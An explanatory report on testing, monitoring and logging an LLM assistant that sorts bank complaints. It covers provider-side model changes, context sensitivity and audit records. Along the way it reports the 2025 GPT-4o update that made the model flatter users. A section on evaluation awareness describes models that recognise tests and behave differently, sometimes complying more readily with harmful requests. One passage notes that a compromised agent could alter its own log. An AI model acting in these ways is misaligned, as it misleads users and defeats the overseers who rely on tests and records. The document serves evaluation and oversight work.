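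Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a small change to the model raises one of the scores by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, and a tester would need about 3,100 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At temperature 0.01, dividing the scores by the temperature makes the gap 100 times larger, so the probability rises to 99.995% and a few runs are enough.

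The method, called B3IT, sends five such prompts three times each. If every prompt were an even tie between two tokens, an unchanged model would return three identical tokens for each of the five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. In tests on nine small models, B3IT had a detection score of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. It found lasting changes on eight of 53 live endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one on 29 January.

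Deployers of the newest closed models cannot use these two methods as published. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model in the interface version of 21 October 2026. These deployers have to compare ordinary sampled answers instead, which takes more runs.

Two other papers from 2026 describe ways to detect companies that substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, although a false alarm rate as high as 17% would be consistent with so few controls. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for providers that substitute the model on only some requests. It first adjusts for differences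 that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that remain improbable for the advertised model.

### An alarm for the complaints assistant

Suppose the assistant escalated 12% of complaints about card payments when the bank approved it, and 400 of these complaints arrive each week. One week it escalates 64 of them, or 16%. The standard error of a weekly rate is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.016

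so this week's rate is about 2.5 standard errors above the baseline. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, in about 1.4% of weeks. That calculation treats the 12% as exact. If the bank had estimated it from 1,000 complaints, the baseline would have its own sampling error, and the gap would shrink to about two standard errors.

The rate may have risen because the model changed or because a card scam brought in more urgent complaints. To tell these apart, the bank can run a fixed set of old complaints through the assistant every week.

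| Live complaints | Fixed complaints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate changes | Labels stay the same | Customers are sending different complaints |
| Escalation rate changes | Labels change | The assistant has changed |
| Escalation rate stays the same | Labels change | The assistant has changed, but the live total hides it |

The assistant includes the bank's own instructions and policy documents, so the bank should check whether its staff changed those before it blames the provider. The fixed set can also miss a change that affects only types of complaint it does not include.

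Close decisions are the most sensitive test cases. Suppose a change lowers the score of "escalate" by 0.5 relative to "routine". A complaint that the assistant used to escalate in 50% of runs drops to 38%, but one that it escalated in 99.9% of runs drops only to 99.8%. Running each 100 times would give the bank a fair chance of noticing the first drop but almost none of noticing the second. The test set still needs some clear, serious complaints, because a large change in those would do the most harm. At two cents a run, testing ten complaints 100 times each would cost $20 a week.

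False alarms multiply when the bank watches many measures, such as separate rates for each product and branch. With 20 measures checked weekly at the 5% level, it should expect

20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52

false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Staff who investigate one every week and find nothing will probably stop taking them seriously.

At the 0.1% level, the bank would expect about one false alarm a year, but it would miss more real changes. The weekly rate for card complaints would have to reach 17.5% to set off the alarm. If the true rate had risen to 16%, the alarm would go off in only about 23% of weeks, compared with 68% at the 5% level.

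Combining several weeks recovers much of the lost sensitivity. Four weeks at 16% would put the combined rate 4.9 standard errors above the baseline, well past the stricter limit. A CUSUM chart, long used in quality control, similarly keeps a running total of the deviations. But if the rate had fallen from 12% to 8%, about 64 complaints that the assistant would once have escalated would have gone to the ordinary queue during the four-week wait. The bank could use the 5% level to trigger an extra run of the fixed set, and investigate fully only if that run or the stricter limit confirms a change.

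### Faults that providers' own tests missed

Providers have far more information than their customers, but they have still released harmful changes without noticing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

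OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results. It did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong with the new version of GPT-4o. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints about flattery. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had received the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions.

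*A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Anthropic, traces the company's faults in August and September 2025 to its serving systems. From 5 August, the router sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault occasionally produced tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A third could exclude the most probable token. It depended on batch size and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

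Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September.

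A deployer would have had little chance of finding the routing fault in its first weeks, because a test of 400 requests would have included only about three misrouted ones. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had repeated trouble while others had none.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that instruction, but one of the broader tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. Users again reported the problems first, and Anthropic's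 tests did not initially reproduce them. None of the three changes affected companies that called the models directly through the developer API.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
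| Missing top token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 for the last confirmed model | About 17 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Short answers in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

A weekly check would have run at most once during the shortest of these faults, and four or five times during the longest. The companies themselves wrote these accounts, which cover problems that many users had already noticed. Smaller faults may have occurred without any explanation.

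### What only the provider can confirm

A deployer that has a fixed test set and reference answers from the day of approval can tell without help that its system's behaviour has changed by more than chance would explain, and roughly when. It can often also rule out a change in its customers' requests as the cause. But it cannot identify the cause from outputs alone, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure.

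A deployer also can't prove that nothing has changed, because its tests may miss a fault that affects few requests. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider could recognise the test prompts and tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did, although they treat routine maintenance as the more basic problem.

Attestation would give deployers a stronger guarantee that a supplied model has not changed. The provider would run the model in a protected part of the hardware and sign each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and software, so any change to the configuration would show in the signed report. This needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a system for managing the keys, which AI services do not yet have at commercial scale.

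For now, the deployer depends on what the provider discloses. Status pages give dates but can be vague. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected interfaces but did not specify whether the answers had become worse or only slower. The bank could ask for more in its contract, including notice of changes to routing, filters and serving software, and access to the old version while it retests. In Singapore, the bank would remain accountable for the model under the MAS guidelines.

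Anthropic could not have warned deployers in advance about its routing fault, because it did not know about the fault. A dated list of changes would still have been useful. A deployer whose results on fixed tests got worse at the end of August 2025 could have seen from the list that the load balancing had changed on the 29th, and told Anthropic where to look.

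## Whether test results hold when the context changes

Even if the provider changes nothing, the assistant may label the same complaint differently because the text around it has changed. Suppose two customers each write, "You charged me twice and now I can't pay my rent." For one of them, this is the first message. The other has already exchanged fifteen messages with the assistant about a lost card. A member of staff sees the same sentence twice, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens each time, and the rest of that sequence can differ in several ways:

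- The provider or the bank may add different hidden instructions, for example for the website and the mobile app.
- The history may contain earlier messages, including the model's own replies.
- A search may retrieve different documents for each customer.
- A tool that looks up the customer's account may return a balance or an error message.
- The software may insert the current date, as the Llama 3.2 template did in the hardware tests described earlier.
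- The same facts may arrive in a different order, or as a paragraph, a list or a form.

An approval test covers only some of these combinations. Researchers have studied format, history and document length in controlled experiments, but there is much less evidence on hidden instructions and the date.

### Prompt format and rigid marking

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed the layout of prompts containing a few worked examples without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Accuracy still depended on format with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so comparing models with a single format could favour one by accident.

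Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompt templates. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a fixed rule picked the option with the highest probability. When the model wrote its answer freely and a second model judged the meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

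On mathematics problems, a rule-based marker that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge model's, so a second model was not essential. Rigid matching therefore explains a large part of the older findings. A team that sees a big drop after a change of format should read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model caused it.

The objection is weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under every template or wrong under every template. That figure was only 52% for a set of hard science questions. The other 27% of all questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes largely cancelled out in the average, as they did with repeated runs, but the bank acts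 on each label.

The real system can also use rigid matching. If the bank's case software recognises only the word "escalate", an answer such as "this should go to a senior handler" fails under the bank's test rules, even though a person would accept it.

Newer agents still show some sensitivity to wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured this by rewriting each task's instructions in five equivalent ways and dividing agents' accuracy on the rewritten tasks by their accuracy on the originals. This ratio varied substantially between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. Renamed fields, new date formats and simulated tool failures made little difference to most agents. Rigid marking probably doesn't explain the sensitivity to wording on the airline tasks, because the grader checks the final database. But the paper caps the ratio at 1, so chance can push it below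 1 but not above, and with 26 airline tasks a small shortfall means little.

### Facts that arrive over several messages

Customers often explain a problem bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what this does to a model's work. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces. Fifteen models then received each instruction in three forms:

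1. The original instruction in one message.
2. All the pieces in one message, as a list.
3. One piece per message, with the model replying each time.

The list served as a control for whether splitting the instruction lost information or made the wording awkward. When the models received all the pieces together in the list, scores stayed at 95% of the original level on average, but they fell by 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading the instruction over just two messages was enough to lower scores.

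Laban and colleagues ran each test ten times to measure loss of ability separately from loss of reliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

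This split needs careful interpretation because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two out of ten runs on such a task still has an aptitude of 100. The result therefore shows that models could still do most of the tasks some of the time, which is of limited use when a model processes each customer complaint only once.

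Setting the temperature to zero reduced unreliability much less in conversations than with single messages. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came at once. In conversation, about 30 points remained even when the simulated user was also at temperature zero. Early differences have many chances to grow in a conversation, as they do in any long output.

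A language model played the user in these conversations. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of them by hand and found that simulation errors had put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. They think real conversations would be harder, because the simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied every fact.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the design with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse when it received the facts bit by bit than when it received complete instructions. Some of those drops will be due to chance, because each comparison used only one run of each form. The size of the effect varied by model and task, and a model that did better with complete instructions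 was not necessarily more robust in conversation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own replies were to blame. They replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result, so a single bad reply can evidently worsen the result.

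*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports larger effects in smaller or older models. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of 48 arithmetic problems when it saw only the user's messages, and 69% when it also saw its own replies. In a longer test, three models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 messages, and the questions were equally difficult throughout. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty messages. When the models instead received a short, correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

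The same experiment shows that checking whether a system's answers agree can miss a failure. As accuracy collapsed, agreement between repeated answers fell far less, and their wording became more similar. The models had settled on a wrong state and were reasoning consistently from it. No measure that Şenol tried gave a reliable early warning across models, though the measures that need repeated answers had complete results for only one of the three models.

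### Long documents and work in many steps

Longer input also reduces accuracy in many models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models that answered questions about documents with inputs of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and one model showed none. For most models, much of the drop came from invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. The comparison used each model's best temperature and hardware at each length, so length was not the only thing that changed.

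Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, varied one element at a time. They gave 19 models real work documents and pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merging it again. Any difference from the original was therefore damage. Each edit began a new session, so errors built up in the document and not in a conversation.

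| GPT-5.4, share of the document preserved | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| Main test, with irrelevant files present | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Main test, without irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |

The irrelevant files simulate a search that returns more than the task needs. They lowered the score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 after twenty, so a short test would have led a team to ignore them.

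Short tests also ranked some models wrongly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 preserved almost the same share after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after twenty, GPT-5 preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64.1%. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs lost at least ten points in the first pair of edits, and by the end of the tenth pair, 55% had lost that much in at least one pair.

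Performance can drop even more for agents that browse the web. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, success rates in one study fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same task came after a long history. The agents mainly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves, although the information they needed was still in the input.

Some models handle long contexts well. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal agents can use evidence from earlier in a conversation, including after software has compressed the history. GPT-5 succeeded on 76 of 100 items in all three states of the conversation, while several open models did much worse as the state changed. A deployer therefore can't assume either that its model will fail in long contexts or that it will work.

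Comparisons without a control are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on opening questions to 59.0 on later ones, but the later questions were different and may have been harder.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a context, and a model may be able to distinguish it from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell tests from real use at rates well above chance.

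Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether the internal activity of six open models differs between tests and real use. They built a measure from matched pairs of prompts, one worded as a test and the other as real use, and then applied it to benchmark questions and real chats. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the measure scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates the score, which may also partly reflect differences in topic and style between the benchmark questions and the chats.

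A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to another 1,000 benchmark prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that such signs were similarly rare in models' written reasoning, with rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Reading the answers is not enough to tell whether models seldom recognise tests or recognise them but seldom say so.

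*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A model may try harder to pass, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because nobody seems likely to get hurt. The size and direction of the effect vary between models, so a tester cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

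Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, where the incentive to behave well is obvious. That incentive is much weaker when the task is sorting complaints about bank fees, so the bank's risk is probably smaller, but precautions take little effort. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that evaluation awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario is realistic. Giving an invented customer a full name and account number may therefore help less than using a request that real customers make. The bank can use real complaints, remove words such as "test" from file names and instructions, and send everything through the normal interface. It can also add a few known complaints to live traffic and compare their labels with those from the approval test.

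### One complaint, alone and after a long conversation

The bank's approval test used complaints that arrived as single messages. To find out whether the result holds in conversation, staff could prepare five versions of the rent complaint, borrowing the controls that Laban, Hayashi and Li used with their colleagues:

| Version | What the assistant receives | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the facts in one message | The original test |
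| B | The same facts in one message, as a list | With A: wording and format |
| C | The same facts over ten messages, with the assistant's replies | With B: the conversation |
| D | As C, with "Acknowledged" in place of each earlier reply | With C: the assistant's own replies |
| E | As A, with last year's complaints policy in place of this year's | With A: the retrieved document |

Staff should generate the whole conversation from scratch for each run of version C. If they saved one conversation and reran only the last step, they would test only one of many possible paths, and that path might produce better results than most.

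Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 4% takes about 420 runs of each version, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two cents a run, testing all five versions would cost $42, and somewhat more in practice because each conversation needs ten replies.

Changing one element at a time shows what causes a problem, but it can miss elements that are harmful only in combination. The irrelevant files, for example, were harmful only in long editing jobs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because six elements with two settings each produce 64 versions.

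The bank therefore also needs a sample of complete contexts from real use. It could run a pilot in which the assistant labels live complaints while staff decide what happens to them, and save everything the model received. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour such as flattery, similarly uses real conversations. At each point, the tested model receives the conversation so far and writes the next reply. Unlike a pilot, this method does not show how a model responds after its own mistakes, because the earlier replies come from the original conversation.

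A purely random sample would contain too few of the difficult contexts. If 5% of urgent complaints follow a long conversation, a sample of 800 would include about 40 of them, and even 40 correct labels would leave a failure rate of 7% possible. The bank should deliberately collect more, perhaps 400, and then weight the results by how common each context is:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Here F is the overall failure rate, w is the share of complaints that arrive in each of the m contexts, and f is the failure rate in that context. Suppose the results look like this:

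| Context | Failure rate | Share now | Share after the bank adds a chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 0.2% | 80% | 60% |
| Short conversation | 0.6% | 15% | 20% |
| Long conversation | 8% | 5% | 20% |
| All complaints | | 0.65% overall | 1.84% overall |

The assistant meets a 1% limit on average today, but it fails badly after long conversations, which a report giving only the average would not show. If the bank later adds a chat window to its app, the average will exceed the limit even though the model and its behaviour in each context have not changed.

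With results for each context, the bank could also approve the assistant for single messages and short conversations and send longer conversations to a person, rather than approve or reject the assistant outright. Zhou and co-authors, quoted by Rao and colleagues, make a similar point that a system may be valuable even if it works only for some inputs.

Alternatively, the bank could summarise a long conversation and have the assistant assess the summary alone. Şenol's results make this promising, but the summaries in that experiment came from a program that always had the right answer. A summary of a customer's messages might leave out the rent. The bank would have to test summarised complaints as another context, starting from the original conversations so that omissions count as failures.

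### How far an approval test predicts behaviour in use

An approval test is a good guide to average performance on complete, single requests like those in the test, as long as the team marks the answers sensibly. It is a weaker guide to longer interactions. *EUDAIMONIA* covers recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found a correlation of 0.73 between their ranks on opening messages and in continued conversations. That is high enough to help in choosing a model, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th in continued conversations, so the first set of ranks would have misled a buyer who needed either model for long conversations.

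More thorough testing can narrow this gap, but some facts do not exist until people use the system. Before launch, the bank can only guess how many customers will write ten messages before they mention the rent. Customers will also adapt. If word spreads that the assistant escalates any message about eviction, some people will mention eviction to get a faster reply, and the assistant will receive a mix of complaints that no earlier sample contained. Li and colleagues' replays exclude such effects by design, because they keep the user's messages fixed whatever the model replies.

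The bank also has to monitor each context separately. Şenol found that 100 messages from one conversation were enough to detect only very large drops in quality, so the bank would have to combine many conversations of similar length. Each month, staff could read 100 complaints that the assistant marked "routine" after a long conversation and 100 it marked "routine" after a single message, and compare the error rates. The bank should also track the share of complaints in each context. If the share from long conversations rose from 5% to 20%, the bank could recalculate the overall failure rate that same week, without waiting for someone to find a mislabelled complaint.

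## What a record must contain to explain an event afterwards

Suppose the bank acted on Tuesday's "routine" label for the rent complaint, and a reviewer found the mislabelled complaint in the ordinary queue three days later. Running the complaint again may give a different label, so only a record from Tuesday can show what the assistant did. How much the bank can learn depends on what it kept. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

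| What the bank kept | What it can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Which label the complaint got | What the model had in front of it |
| The full input and configuration | Whether the instructions and documents were right and, while the same model is available, how often this input fails | What happened along the way, if the run had several steps |
| A trace, which links every model and tool response in order | Which step went wrong, and whether a change to the bank's own software would have stopped it | How likely the model was to respond as it did |
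| The means to re-run the model exactly | Whether the system really produces this output, and what it does with another input or random seed | Whether the output was right |

Since a deployer can rarely re-run a hosted model exactly, a trace is usually the most complete record it can keep.

### What replay can and cannot show

Replaying a past run means stepping through it with stored responses in place of new calls to the model and tools. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes open-source software that does this. For each request to the model, the software computes a hash from the messages, model name, tool definitions and output format, and stores the response under that hash. During a replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored response. If someone has edited the prompt, the hash no longer matches, and the software makes a new call to the model. A stricter mode compares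 the new run with the old one event by event and stops at the first difference, which exposes faults such as code that reads the computer's clock.

If the bank replayed Tuesday's run 100 times, it would get "routine" every time, because the software would be reading the label from a file. This would happen whether the model's chance of choosing that label was 1% or 99%. Nakajima likewise notes that replay is deterministic because the log already exists, but that running the agent again may give a different result. To estimate the model's chance of choosing "routine", the bank has to send the stored input to the live model many times.

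The same software can branch a run, using stored responses up to a chosen event and live calls after it. The bank could branch Tuesday's run just after the assistant retrieved its documents, then ask for the label 100 times. That would show how often the assistant fails with those documents, but not how often it retrieves them. To measure that, the bank would have to run the whole task repeatedly from the start.

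Replay is particularly useful for testing repairs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers choose which steps run live with new code and which come from the record. In one of its six test incidents, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replayed the model's faulty order into a corrected trading tool, which blocked it.

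They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51, including every change that would have let the recorded error through again. Another 110 were undetectable because they did not change the result for the one recorded input. A bank that builds a test from the rent complaint has the same problem, since a repair that works for that complaint may fail on the next customer's wording. Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so their results show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform on a real agent.

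Buyers should check what a vendor means by "replay". In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses the word to mean running an agent again under stated conditions and comparing the records. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes a tool that records tasks so that an agent can reuse the experience on similar ones. The tool does not aim to copy the original run exactly.

### A log entry for the rent complaint

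The bank's entry for Tuesday's run might look like this. The model name and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 48213. Received 10 November 2026, 09:14:02 UTC; answered 09:14:07 |
| Exact input | "You have charged me the same fee twice and now I can't pay my rent." Web form, no earlier messages |
| Hidden instructions | The bank's instructions, version 14, full text attached. Provider's own instructions: not visible |
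| Retrieved documents | Complaints policy 2025, section 4, full text attached. The 2026 policy was in force |
| Model version | Requested "model-a-2026-08"; the response gave the same name |
| Settings | Reasoning effort low; limit of 500 tokens; temperature not sent |
| Tool calls | 1. Policy search for "duplicate fee": returned the section above. 2. Account lookup for customer 7731: returned two $35 fees on 6 November. Both calls used the assistant's own account |
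| Output | "Routine. The refunds team can correct a duplicate fee." Label read by the bank's software: "routine" |
| Reasoning summary | "The policy classes duplicate fees as routine." |
| Checks applied | Label is on the permitted list: passed. No check on content |
| Human decision | None before the label took effect. Added 13 November, 10:20: reviewer changed the label to "escalate" |

Several of these details address gaps that Khatchadourian found in the logs of an experiment with financial agents. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the program had not sent that setting. The bank's entry therefore lists what its software actually sent. When the program could not find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in a default without marking it, so nobody could later separate the model's decisions from the program's. The bank avoids this by keeping both the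 raw output and the label its software read from it. The program also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions changed between runs, which most needed explaining, and left their tool results blank. The bank's reviewer instead adds a dated line and leaves the original entry unchanged.

A record needs to include tool calls even when the agent's decision is right. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent investigated a negative trade price three times and chose "quarantine" each time, but it called the tool that alerts a person only on the first run. In a log of decisions alone, the three runs would have looked identical. Across 50 cases of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time but used the same sequence of tools only 26% of the time.

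Standard software may not record the hidden instructions. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examined what eight toolkits for building agents leave on disk. Six kept enough to rebuild the whole conversation, but only two of those also stored the hidden instructions. Most of the others left them in the program's code, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

An agent that acts more independently needs a longer entry. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents. They recommend recording the agent's memory and any changes to it, the origin of outside data, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. They also recommend recording how much independence the design allowed and how much the agent had during the incident. They warn that a compromised agent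 could alter its own log, so the bank should store entries where the assistant cannot edit them.

### The matching departure record

A log entry records what happened but not whether it was a fault. Identifying a fault requires a second record that compares the event with the bank's written requirements.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Run 48213 |
| Expected behaviour | Escalate any complaint in which the customer cannot pay for housing, food or heating, in at least 99 of 100 runs (requirements version 3) |
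| Observed behaviour | Labelled "routine"; the complaint waited three days |
| Repeat runs | 34 of 100 failed with the stored input: 25 "routine" and 9 "refer". With the 2026 policy in place of the 2025 one, 31 of 100 failed |
| Suspected source | Sampling. Weekly test set unchanged, so no sign of version drift |
| Severity | High: risk of missed rent. First miss since launch on 2 November |
| Action | From 13 November, staff confirm every "routine" label. Rewrite the instruction on hardship, add this complaint to the approval test and run the whole test again |
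| Owner | Head of complaints; due 27 November |

The repeat runs failed 34 times in 100, so the true failure rate for this complaint is probably between 25% and 44%, far above the 1% limit. The count excludes Tuesday's run, which the bank chose because it failed, as including it would bias the estimate upwards. At two cents a run, both sets together cost $4. The bank should do them within days, because runs done after the provider changes the model would measure a different system.

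In the second set of runs, replacing last year's policy lowered the failures only from 34 to 31, a difference well within chance. Without these runs, anyone reading the log would blame the old policy. With 100 runs in each set, the old policy could still be adding as much as 16 percentage points to the failure rate, so the bank should fix the document search too. But fixing only the search would probably leave most of the failures in place.

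### Standards for logs

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970, the planned standard for AI logs, had reached its final draft. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support compliance with the AI Act's logging duty.

The November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), suggests that a log entry can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and an indicator of severity. Developers must choose which events to log according to risk, rather than follow one fixed list, and must explain and justify the choice in their technical documentation. The documentation must also state what the system does if logging fails, for example because storage is full. The bank would have to decide whether its assistant may keep labelling complaints without a log.

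Under the draft, three kinds of event can trigger logging: ordinary operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention. Ordinary operation includes a user's request and its outcome. Much of the required content in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technical association's summary of the draft, concerns recognised errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. A wrong label produces no error message, so on Tuesday the software would have logged the mislabelled rent complaint as an ordinary event. The bank can judge the error's severity only later, in the departure record.

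Different monitoring tools use different names for the same details, such as the model, the provider and the number of tokens. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has conventions that give these details shared names, and it has extended them quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), successive versions added tool definitions and evaluation results, then document retrieval, then reasoning tokens.

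These conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reported that they moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. Some names have already changed. The provider field, for example, was "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advises existing software to keep using the older version by default. Two of the bank's tools could therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name would miss entries that use the other. The bank should store the version of the convention with each entry.

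An organisation should also check whether its monitoring tools record the text of prompts and responses. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that explaining a bad answer usually requires reading both, and that standard conventions avoid capturing this sensitive data by default. A bank that relied on the defaults might know which model answered a customer's complaint about rent and how long it took, but not what the customer wrote.

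### What to keep from tests

An approval test needs its own archive. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) offers a useful model. The guidelines are for researchers, but a bank's test is also an experiment that someone else may need to repeat.

Sharing some files does not ensure that others can reproduce a result. In a check of 85 research papers from 2024, 18 used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials. Only five of those 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

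Under the guidelines, researchers should report the model's version, configuration and any customisation, and document the prompts and the rest of the system around the model. They should also report session traces, check outputs against human judgement and state the study's limitations. For the bank, that means archiving the test complaints with their correct labels, every output, the marking rules, the number of runs, and the exact instructions and documents the assistant used.

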